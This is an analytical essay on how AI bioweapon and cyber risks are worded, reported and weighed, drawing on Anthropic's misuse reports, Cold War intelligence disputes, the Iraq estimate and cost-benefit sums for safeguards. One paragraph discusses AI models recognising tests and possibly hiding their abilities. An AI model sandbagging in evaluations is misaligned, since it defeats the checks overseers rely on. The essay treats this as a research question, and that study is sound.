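Anthropic used the first phrase in 2025 to explain its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out". The words "close enough" matter because a developer that had run no tests could also truthfully say that it could not rule out the danger. The statement becomes informative when the developer says how close the result came, as Anthropic did by publishing an uplift of 2.53-fold beside its 2.8-fold limit.

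Kent noticed that "could" can mean either that something is possible or that somebody has the capability to do it, as in "the Soviets could develop such a radar, though we have no evidence that they are doing so". Anyone who writes in a safety report that a model "could enable" an attack should therefore state whether tests have shown that the model has this ability or have only failed to rule it out.

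When a report says there is "no evidence", readers usually cannot tell how hard anyone looked. Transformer reported that AI "didn't significantly help" novices in Active Site's laboratory trial. To a statistician, this means only that luck could explain the difference between the groups, but in ordinary speech it means that AI hardly helped, which the trial was too small to show.

"On the cusp" suggests that something is about to happen. OpenAI used the phrase to describe GPT-5.2 in December 2025, when it discussed whether its models could help novices cause severe biological harm. But by July the company had already described its models as close to that threshold. A developer can keep using the phrase for years and no one can prove it wrong, unless the developer also says what result would count as crossing the threshold.

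Whether uplift is "meaningful" depends on who chooses the threshold. Most people would probably call Opus 4's uplift meaningful, yet it was within Anthropic's acceptable range. If a writer states the threshold, readers can decide for themselves whether uplift above it is meaningful.

### How "could support" became "develop"

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that scientists had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This wording describes what the research could be used for, not what the scientists intended. The company also said it did not consider the cases evidence that Claude was contributing to imminent biological threats. News coverage added claims about the scientists' purpose, attempts to build weapons, and finally weapons development itself.

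Several outlets added a purpose but presented it as uncertain. CBS News wrote of "possible biological weapons development". Volz's New York Times story and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* both had "possible efforts" in their headlines. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* also said that Anthropic did not know whether the researchers were trying to develop a deadly pathogen. ABC News' headline stayed closest to the original with "could have supported biological weapons", but the article called the people involved "bad actors", a judgement Anthropic had avoided in the biology cases.

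Other outlets dropped the uncertainty and reported attempts as fact. Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude*, said those efforts aimed to develop biological weapons. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, described research as attempts to build them.

The strongest versions reported that weapons development was already happening. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) also called the scientists "bad actors". Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* described case studies of models "being used to develop biological weapons", and mentioned only at the end that Anthropic had not claimed that the scientists intended harm. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to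 develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons".

Many of these headlines also exaggerated the protection by saying that Anthropic had "blocked" the work, when Claude had given some help in all five cases before the company banned the accounts. WDBO, an American radio station, reported in a subheading that the company "can't claim its models do no harm", which covers harm of every kind. Anthropic had said only that it could not extend its assurance about dangerous biological research to its newest models.

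Anthropic was partly responsible for these readings. It put the cases in a chapter on "biological misuse", in a report that also covered spyware sellers and fraudsters, and said it was publishing the report out of a duty to disclose "malicious misuse". An editor could easily conclude that the scientists were malicious too. But a short headline could still have been accurate: "Anthropic bans scientists whose research could aid weapons; aims unknown".

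Something similar had happened in February 2026, after Anthropic reported that two Claude models had, in tests, knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quoted that qualification. NDTV's headline, *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, did not indicate that the cases occurred in tests.

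### Two sentences rewritten

A careful statement names the person who might cause harm, the task, and the baseline. It gives a likelihood, states confidence separately, and says what would change the judgement. Take an invented alarmist sentence: "AI will soon let a lone terrorist start a pandemic." Using Righetti's figures, it could become:

> An epidemic started by a lone attacker could kill millions of people. Without AI, there is about a 0.15% chance each year that a lone attacker or very small group starts one that kills at least 10,000. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus and helped them plan an attack, the chance would be about 1% a year, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Nobody has shown that current models give that much help. Confidence in these figures is low because they depend on guesses about how many people would try. The estimate should rise if graduates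 in a laboratory trial do far better with current models than without them, and fall if a large trial finds little benefit.

The rewrite follows Mastrandrea and colleagues' advice to assess a cause separately from its effect. It distinguishes whether AI gives this much help from how much the danger would grow if it did. The original sentence presented both as settled.

An equally dismissive sentence might be: "There is no evidence that chatbots help amateurs make viruses." Active Site's results support a more informative version:

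> In a 2025 trial, about 5% of novices with AI completed the core laboratory steps for making a harmless virus within eight weeks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. The models in the trial are very unlikely (less than 10%) to make a novice five times as likely to succeed, but they might double the chance. Confidence in this judgement is moderate because it rests on one trial in which nine people succeeded. The trial did not test the models available in late 2026. A new trial of those models, with about 320 people in each group, would have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

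The original sentences contradict each other, but one person could sign both rewrites.

The rewrites are also much longer, and critics of careful wording argue that it fails to move anyone. Kent heard a similar objection from colleagues he called "poets", who thought a writer could convey only a general impression. He admitted that many readers would miss the exact meaning however hard the writer worked, but said he deplored this and was not reconciled to it.

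Coverage of Anthropic's report suggests that a hedged claim can attract attention. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, said the research "could contribute" to biological weapons. It also quoted Greg Casar, a congressman seeking a ban on "superintelligent" AI, who said the country was relying on companies to "voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". But Casar's words left out the uncertainty, which gives the critics some support. A writer can still make a warning forceful without inflating the likelihood, by putting the severity first and saying what people should do. The details can follow for readers who need them.

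Other critics object that numbers suggest more precision than the evidence allows. The UK government cites this as its reason for using words in assessments and publishing the percentages separately. According to an article published by the CIA, the American Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976 but later stopped. A former American analyst argues in *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, that even seven bands are too many and proposes four. He recalls that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments he wrote or edited used the official scale.

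Four bands would make it even harder to describe changes in a risk that is already below 5%, though they may be enough for forecasting an election. Replacing a number with a word only hides the imprecision, as Kent found when his colleagues' private odds ran from 20% to 80%. Budescu and colleagues recommend giving both the word and a range of numbers, with the width of the range matched to the evidence. When the volunteers in their experiment saw narrower ranges, they gave narrower ranges of their own.

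A probability should also come with its source. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) points out that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with different kinds of statistics, so the same percentage does not always mean the same thing. The difference is even greater in AI risk, where 5% may be the share of laboratory attempts that succeeded or the median guess of a panel. Writers who know only the order of magnitude can give a range with its source, such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 100 a year, according to expert judgement".

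## Alarmism and dismissal as errors of reasoning

The words "alarmist" and "dismissive" are more useful for describing errors in handling evidence than for describing high or low estimates of a danger, though people often use them for the latter. An alarmist treats evidence of danger as stronger than it is, or holds a suspicion that no evidence could weaken. A dismissive person treats gaps in the evidence as a sign of safety, or rejects evidence for reasons unrelated to its quality. How worried someone is therefore doesn't by itself show whether they are reasoning well.

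The outcome also does not settle who reasoned well. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) pointed out that an analyst can do meticulous work and be completely wrong, or careless work and be completely right. It is fairer to judge people by what they knew at the time and what they did when they learned more. Two Cold War disputes make this possible because the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson challenged the American government in both, correctly in the first and wrongly in the second.

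### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal poisons against people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Many of the alleged victims were Hmong, a highland people in Laos whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists. Refugees described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain, left sticky spots on leaves and roofs, and made people vomit blood. By the end of that year, the alleged toll in Laos was at least 6,500 deaths in 260 attacks (Tucker, 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*).

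Haig had the refugees' accounts, samples of the yellow material, and results from a University of Minnesota laboratory that had detected trichothecenes, a family of fungal toxins. Sharon Watson, a military toxicologist, had noticed that these toxins cause symptoms similar to those the refugees described. This evidence made toxin warfare a reasonable hypothesis. But Haig presented it as a finding ("We have now found physical evidence"), although the claim relied on essentially one laboratory and on interviews that the American embassy in Bangkok had once called "raw information rather than confirmed fact".

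The evidence began to weaken four months later. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) recounts that a British government scientist looked at a sample under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples, with the same result. American officials fitted the pollen into their theory. Watson told reporters that it helped the dried poison lodge in victims' lungs, and called the combination a "very clever, clever mixture".

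Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, then found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. A weapon made in a Soviet factory would be unlikely to vary like that. When Meselson and a colleague described the spots to Thomas Seeley, who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, he told them they were bee droppings. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched a swarm, flying almost too high to see, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. Chinese scientists had traced a similar scare to bee droppings in 1977, but Western investigators didn't learn of their article until 1983.

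Other laboratories also failed to confirm the toxin results. A US Army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes in any of them, and British, Swedish and French laboratories found none either. The government's defenders replied that the toxins had decayed before the other laboratories tested for them. Tucker cites navy research in which trichothecenes disappeared from leaf surfaces within a week. But Minnesota's highest reading came from material sent to the laboratory seven months after the alleged attack, which is hard to reconcile with rapid decay. Timing also casts doubt on the blood tests. In monkeys, traces of the toxin in blood were a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours, but refugees gave their samples weeks after the alleged attacks.

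The government had also stated that people who had not been attacked tested negative, but an internal report from 1987 listed 24 of 146 such people (16%) as positive. Nearly 40% of the blood and urine samples from alleged victims had tested positive. Even if these figures are taken at face value, a positive result was only about two and a half times as common among alleged victims, so it was weak evidence of an attack.

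The first interviewers had relied on interpreters who chose only people claiming to be eyewitnesses. From November 1983, a joint team from the State and Defense departments rechecked the accounts. One man who had described attacks seen "with his own eyes" now said he had heard about them from others. Three families whose houses stood ten metres apart could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. In 1985 the team told Washington that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support any conclusion. The government never acknowledged this publicly.

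Bee droppings don't prove that nobody used chemical weapons. Officials objected that bees had been around for centuries, while the reports came from places where communist forces were fighting rebels. They also said the reports matched intelligence about military operations, but that match is weaker evidence if witnesses could not date the attacks. In 2001 Tucker still considered it a mystery whether some other chemical was involved. Meselson and Robinson conclude that nobody used anything beyond riot-control agents. Their best argument is that refugees brought out many samples of yellow spots, yet nobody recovered a chemical rocket or shell.

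### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biology site called Compound 19. The Soviet government blamed meat from infected animals. American intelligence agencies came to believe that anthrax spores had escaped from the site. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) uses declassified documents to trace what each side knew.

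| Period | American intelligence agencies | Meselson |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–80 | Emigrants' rumours of an accident; signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19; a visit by the defence minister | The intelligence reports, which the CIA asked him to review; an American professor living in the city who had noticed nothing unusual |
| 1986–88 | More second-hand accounts; the Soviet explanation, which they thought fabricated | Soviet doctors' account of 96 cases, with autopsy data; reports that animals had died before people |
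| 1992–93 | President Boris Yeltsin's admission that the military site was to blame | Autopsy slides, interviews with families, victims' addresses and workplaces, wind records |

In October 1979 the CIA treated an accident as one possible explanation and judged the evidence insufficient. By 1980, after it had seen signs of a military response, it called the case circumstantial but "compelling". Meselson had reasons to doubt that judgment. The agencies believed that some victims had inhaled spores and others had later eaten contaminated meat, but the reports contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax, and most of them were second-hand.

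In 1988, after Soviet doctors had presented their cases at meetings in the United States, Meselson called the tainted-meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. This was defensible as a claim about plausibility, and he and the colleagues who attended the meetings thought the case still needed more evidence. But in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation, which went too far. The doctors' presentation was weak evidence because the Soviet government controlled the records and the city, and would have wanted to present a convincing story whether or not it was true.

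Meselson had been asking to visit Sverdlovsk for years, and in June 1992 the Russians let him in. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his team worked from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews and a list used to compensate families. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) placed 60 of 66 patients in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19. Animals had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, a pattern that tainted meat would not explain.

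The wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April and rarely did so during the rest of the month. Five patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes near the site, starting that Monday. The first confirmed animal deaths were on 5 April, a day after the first recorded human illness, whereas the Soviet account said animals fell ill in late March. Autopsy slides showed the damage that inhaled anthrax causes.

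The American agencies were right about the source, but because the outbreak lasted nearly two months, they wrongly inferred that contaminated meat must have caused the later deaths. Forgotten research from the 1950s had shown that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms. The size of the leak is still disputed. An American estimate in 1986 was up to ten kilograms of spores, while Meselson's team put it below one gram. The smaller amount could have come from research allowed under the treaty banning biological weapons, but Ken Alibek, the defector from the Soviet programme, described industrial production at the site.

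Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, judged Meselson "not so right" about Sverdlovsk but credited him with changing his position. Meselson had looked for evidence that could prove him wrong, and he published it when he found it. By contrast, Tucker found in 2001 that Watson and other analysts still stood by the yellow rain accusation.

### Iraq in 2002

American intelligence agencies made a more consequential error in October 2002, when they judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992.

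The suspicion was reasonable. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. Iraq later admitted to about 30,000 litres, and it had deceived inspectors for years. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, faults analysts for letting their suspicion that Iraq had kept some weapons become a presumption, but not for having the suspicion.

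American analysts had earlier judged only that Iraq could have biological weapons. They changed "could have" to "has" largely because of one man, an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, who described mobile factories. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not let the Americans do so directly. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Department circulated almost 100 reports based on what he told that service. In December 2000, analysts still warned that they had a single source and could not confirm production. By October 2001, they judged that Iraq was producing at least three biological agents.

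Three other people seemed to corroborate Curveball, with one report each. American officials had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, so it was included in the October estimate. Another recanted in 2003. The CIA formally disowned Curveball's reports in May 2004. Many reports from one liar feel like confirmation because they arrive separately, even though they are no better evidence than a single report.

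The error spread to judgments about chemical weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* describes how Curveball's claims about biological weapons "pushed" experts on chemical weapons to be bolder too, although he claimed no knowledge of their subject. The agencies had also drafted and approved the whole estimate in about three weeks, without sending it to outside experts. A senior official told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus".

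### Habits that exaggerate a danger

The intelligence failures on Iraq are a clear example of stacked assumptions. Senate investigators called the practice "layering", which the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* explains as building on earlier judgements without carrying their uncertainties forward. If a conclusion requires four judgements to be true, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only 41% likely (0.8⁴). An analyst who treats each probable judgement as certain before moving to the next will report the conclusion as fact.

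The claim that "anyone can now make a plague" assumes that an untrained person can get good advice from a model, follow it, obtain the materials, produce a dangerous virus and release it so that it spreads. Nearly all the novices in Active Site's trial failed to complete even the core laboratory work. Release is a separate obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and a working nerve agent, but Transformer reports that its crude method of release in Tokyo limited the deaths to 14 in an attack that might have killed hundreds. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed remained more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. The claim that some trained people can now do some of the work faster would be much easier to defend.

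Alarmists also tend to treat the worst case as a forecast. The Senate committee found that analysts presumed that if Iraq could do something to advance its weapons programmes, it would. When the agencies admitted uncertainty in the 2002 estimate, they sometimes suggested only that the truth might be worse, as when they judged that they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts. They should also have considered the possibility that there was little to see. Similarly, an AI developer that describes the most dangerous thing its model might do has described only one end of a range of possible outcomes. Readers also need to know how likely that outcome is and what the least dangerous outcome would be.

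The hardest habit to correct is treating every result as support for a suspicion. Iraq had bought aluminium tubes that it said were for rockets. They had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets it had already declared, but most agencies thought they were for making nuclear fuel and described the rocket explanation as a cover story. When United Nations inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no active weapons programmes, many analysts discounted that too. The pollen in yellow rain had also been interpreted to fit the original suspicion.

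AI researchers face this problem because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A low score could mean that a model lacks an ability or that it is hiding it. Researchers are right to investigate concealment, but if they read a high score as danger and a low score as concealment, no result can reassure them and the test is pointless. They can avoid this by deciding in advance what would count as evidence that the model is not hiding anything.

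### Habits that hide a danger

The most common way to dismiss a danger is to demand proof. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official, defended the yellow rain accusation by arguing that intelligence is never complete, that the world is "not a courtroom", and that waiting for certainty could have endangered thousands of people. His general point is sound. Tucker suggests that a government might need only a preponderance of evidence to express concern or ask for an inspection, and stronger evidence if it wants other countries to impose sanctions. But this doesn't excuse Haig for announcing a discovery when he could have expressed a concern.

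A second habit is to judge a claim by the interests of the person making it. The Soviet news agency dismissed American questions about Sverdlovsk as part of a plan to speed up the arms race. The accusation was politically useful to Washington, but it was also true. Meselson may have made a subtler version of the same mistake. Wampler and Blanton think that the collapse of the yellow rain case probably strengthened his doubts about Sverdlovsk, because both allegations came from the same agencies. An agency's record is some evidence of its reliability, but it could not show where the victims had been on 2 April.

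Someone could have used the same argument against him, since he had campaigned for years against biological weapons and the yellow rain charge threatened the treaties he supported. Anyone who rejected his bee theory for that reason would have been wrong. When the American government's own team went to check the theory in April 1984, a shower of bee droppings fell on two of its members.

AI companies attract similar suspicions. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs describes accusations that they generate panic to advertise how powerful their models are, and quotes a reader's response to Anthropic's September 2026 report: "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair, since Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and institutions. That is a reason to let an independent body examine the records, but it doesn't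 show that the cases were invented. A company may also have a motive not to publish a frightening report, since it could bring regulation and lawsuits as well as advertise the company's product.

The argument that the information is already on the internet is more substantial, because it is about what people could find without a model. In January 2024 a US government commission on biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon, since they provided no information beyond what was already online. The premise may well have been true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can also make existing information easier to find and put together. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, told Transformer that there is a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting all the information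 together by asking a question, and searching for the pieces and probably failing.

To test the argument that AI adds little to what people can find online, trials can give both groups internet access and only one group AI. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, AI still helped novices a great deal with problems on a computer, but in Active Site's laboratory trial it made little measurable difference. The argument is therefore wrong as a general rule, though it may be true of a particular task, and anyone who uses it should have to show that it is.

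### The 2024 review and what followed

In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues published *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the best-known sceptical assessment of AI and biological weapons. They reviewed the public research on chatbots that could help people find information and plan an attack, and on specialised tools that could help scientists design dangerous organisms or toxins. They concluded that current models posed no immediate risk.

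Their evidence on chatbots came mainly from four studies. In the first, groups of students used models to plan a biological attack, but there was no comparison group using only the internet. RAND included one in a study of 45 participants, as did OpenAI in a study of 100, and neither found that the models gave a statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't publish full details. A consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in the last three studies, so they were less independent than they looked.

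Peppin and colleagues criticised this research as immature and often speculative. That criticism weakens their conclusion that there is "no immediate risk", because poor studies better support the conclusion that nobody knows. They also inferred from the lack of a statistically significant benefit that models did not meaningfully increase the danger, although small studies can miss large effects. Several of the reviewers worked for AI developers, including Cohere and Mistral, but a reader could find these faults in the argument without knowing that.

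They were more careful than many people who cite them. They limited the conclusion to existing models, asked for studies of the whole path from information to harm, and warned that dismissing the danger "would be irresponsible".

Some of the review was soon out of date. Within six months, o3 had beaten most expert virologists at troubleshooting, and Claude Opus 4 had raised people's scores on attack plans in the kind of study that had earlier found little effect. Peppin and colleagues had also advised policymakers to concentrate on models built or adapted for biology, citing research in which general models struggled to beat specialised ones. Yet o3 and Opus 4 are both general models. The distinction may not last either. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects general AI agents to operate the specialised tools on a user's behalf.

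Other parts of the review have held up well. It stressed that information is only an early step and that laboratory skill and equipment remain serious barriers. The results of Active Site's trial, which used stronger models than any the review had covered, are consistent with this, and no AI-enabled biological attack is publicly known.

The judgement that 2024's models posed no immediate risk was therefore probably correct, though the evidence for it was thin. We can infer little from it about the models of December 2026. Anyone who quotes it today as a description of current AI is mistaken, because it rests on tests of GPT-4 and Claude 3 and was carefully worded not to cover later models.

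### The cyber warnings of 2026

Warnings about cyberattacks, including those that led to the Fable 5 export controls in June 2026, were tested sooner. CyberScoop reported in November 2026, in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

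The prediction that more people would carry out more attacks was right, but the prediction that AI would give attackers unprecedented powers has not been confirmed so far. Nothing in the British account suggests a catastrophe or an unfamiliar method, yet an alarmist would say the autumn's attacks confirmed both predictions.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that a threat isn't serious because it is "not new". If an organisation's defences stop 99% of attempts, ten out of 1,000 attempts succeed. If automation lets attackers make 5,000 attempts, fifty succeed, without any new technique. The agency's remark about good practice is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it describes what would happen if everyone followed it, and many organisations don't.

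The truly new attacks may be the ones nobody has detected, which is a reason to keep looking. But anyone who argues this without saying what traces such attacks should leave is making the same argument that analysts made about Iraq's missing weapons.

The British findings also bear on whether withdrawing one company's best product would help. If attackers used cheap open models because those were good enough, they would lose little from the withdrawal. But they may have used those models because the best ones were well guarded, and the public evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

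### When the disaster never comes

If an epidemic or a deadly cyberattack has not happened, people will say that the warnings were wrong. How much a quiet year counts against a warning depends on how likely the warning said the disaster was. Compare each of these forecasts with a rival who puts the yearly chance at 1%:

| Chance of disaster this year, according to the warning | Chance of a quiet year if the warning is right | How strongly one quiet year favours the rival |
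|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 1.01 to 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 9.9 to 1 |

A year without a disaster is strong evidence against a forecast that one was nearly certain, but almost no evidence against a forecast of 10%, which also made a quiet year likely. Even ten quiet years in a row would favour a forecast of 1% a year over one of 10% by only about 2.6 to 1. Most serious warnings about AI and biological weapons involve yearly chances well below 10%, so the absence of a disaster so far is very weak evidence against them. It would be stronger evidence if many people had made determined attempts with AI and failed, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how many have tried.

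A warning may also prevent the disaster it describes. In late 1983 Reagan officials reported that lethal yellow rain attacks had fallen sharply, and credited American pressure on Moscow. Meselson and his colleagues replied that reports would also have fallen if there had never been any attacks and interviewers had become less credulous. Both explanations predicted the decline, so it was not evidence for one over the other. The team that re-examined earlier witnesses had a better method, because honest and mistaken accounts should hold up differently under questioning.

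A developer that filters biology questions will face the same puzzle if no AI-assisted epidemic occurs. The filter may have stopped an attacker, the model may have been less useful than the developer feared, or nobody may have tried. Without checking what the filter blocked and what people can do with unfiltered models, the developer can't claim the lack of an epidemic as a success, and critics can't claim it as proof that the filter was pointless.

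People who warn of a catastrophe can make their warnings easier to judge by naming smaller signs that should appear first. A forecast that AI would make hacking cheaper implied that attacks would multiply within months, and they did. Similarly, if AI will soon let novices make viruses, the next large laboratory trial should show a clear difference between novices with AI and those without it. If a trial large enough to detect a difference shows none, the forecasters should lower their estimates, even though the epidemic they fear could still happen.

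## Choosing a response under uncertainty

Governments and companies have to act on the estimates they have, even though forecasters can revise those estimates as new results come in. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s over how much of the decision about how to act falls to the scientists who supply the evidence, and whether a scientist should demand stronger evidence for a claim when a mistake would do more harm.

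### Stakes and scientific acceptance

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments in their work. Part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses, and no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain. They have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. People want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had required before accepting that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

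Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let others decide whether to accept them. Tests on a batch of polio vaccine may make its safety probable enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey, but not for a doctor to inoculate a child. A scientist who declared the batch safe or unsafe would give one of them the wrong advice, but both can use the probability to decide.

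Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey considered this among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that ordinary science seems not to fit it, since textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without probabilities. He thought such difficulties might refute his own account but could not save Rudner's.

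In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas answers Jeffrey by pointing to choices that scientists make before they have any probability to report. They choose a method, decide which data to trust and interpret the results, and they can err at each step. In animal tests of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, researchers must decide how large a difference in cancer rates counts as significant. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both errors. Officials who receive the finished result rarely hear about these choices, so they cannot weigh the consequences themselves.

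Active Site's laboratory trial had a 36% chance of detecting a near doubling in novices' success, with a 5% chance of a false positive. Accepting a 20% chance of a false positive would have raised the chance of detection to more than 60%. A vaccine laboratory worried about needless restrictions and a health ministry worried about an epidemic could reasonably prefer different false-positive rates.

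Philosophers have not settled the matter. Henschen (2021) argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas fails to refute Jeffrey, while *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Both sides can still accept that researchers should publish their counts and the whole range of plausible effects, as Active Site did, so that readers can apply a stricter or looser standard than the researchers chose. A report that gives only "no significant uplift" has already applied a judgment about whether a false alarm or a missed risk matters more.

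High stakes can justify acting on a lower likelihood of harm, but they don't justify overstating that likelihood. Douglas agrees that value judgements are not evidence that a hypothesis is true. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4, the 2.53-fold uplift was a measurement, while the 2.8-fold limit included a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Someone who thinks Anthropic tolerates too much risk can reject the limit and still accept the measurement.

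### When a measure is worth its cost

Jeffrey's rule for making the decision is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Let *p* be the yearly likelihood of a disaster and *L* the loss it would cause. A proposed measure costs *C* a year and removes a share *r* of the risk. Without the measure, the expected yearly loss is *pL*. With it, the expected loss and the cost together come to *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *C*. The measure is worth taking when this total is smaller:

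*p*(1 − *r*)*L* + *C* < *pL*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *r*)*L* from both sides leaves *C* < *prL*, so the measure is worth its cost when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*rL*)

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would halve the risk of a $1 trillion loss. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the annual probability of the loss without the safeguard is above $100 million ÷ (0.5 × $1 trillion), or 1 in 5,000.

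| Yearly likelihood of the disaster | Expected loss prevented each year | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | Yes |
| 1 in 5,000 | $100 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | No |

Two experts who estimate the risk at 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 should both support the safeguard, despite their tenfold disagreement about the danger. An expert who estimates it at 1 in 100,000 should oppose the safeguard at this price but support an equally effective one that costs $1 million.

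Official lists of risks sometimes exclude such cases. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the British government's security risk assessment leaves out anything with an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. This floor keeps the list short and excludes purely imaginary threats. But if the loss would be $1 trillion, a $1 million safeguard that halves the risk is worth buying as long as the likelihood is at least 1 in 500,000.

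### What better evidence is worth

An official may not know which expert to believe. Suppose 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 seem equally credible. The average is about 1 in 2,000, which is above the threshold, so the official should pay for the safeguard. If the true figure is 1 in 100,000, however, the safeguard will cost $100 million and prevent only $5 million in expected losses. Perfect information would avoid this waste, and there is an even chance that the waste would otherwise occur. For that year's decision, the information is therefore worth at most

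0.5 × ($100 million − $5 million) = $47.5 million

A real study would be worth less because it could be wrong. If it identified the right figure 80% of the time, it would be worth nothing for this decision. Even after a reassuring result, the official should give the higher figure a 20% chance. The safeguard would then prevent an expected $104 million in losses, slightly more than it costs, so the official should adopt it whatever the study finds. A study that was right 90% of the time could change the decision and would be worth about $23 million.

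If the two credible figures were 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, even perfect information would be worth nothing, because the safeguard's benefits would exceed its cost either way. People who want to postpone a measure until there is more research should therefore say which result would change the decision. They should also count the cost of waiting. In the example with 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, going without the safeguard for a year gives up an average net benefit of $152.5 million. If the safeguard is easy to drop, the official would do better to adopt it, pay for the study at the same time, and drop it if the risk turns out to be low.

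These sums are large compared with the $1.9 million cost of Active Site's trial, though that trial addressed only one part of the problem.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares totals, so its result doesn't depend on who bears the burden. A filter on biology questions may slightly protect billions of people while placing most of the burden on a few thousand virologists. A government could compensate them, for instance by paying for quick exemptions, but the formula doesn't require this.

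Who bears the costs also affects what companies will do voluntarily. Suppose a company would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion of a $1 trillion loss. The $100 million safeguard is worth buying for the company only if the yearly likelihood exceeds 1 in 50, but the public should want it above 1 in 5,000. Between those figures, even a company that calculates correctly has a financial reason to refuse. This is an argument for regulation, or for making companies insure against more of the harm.

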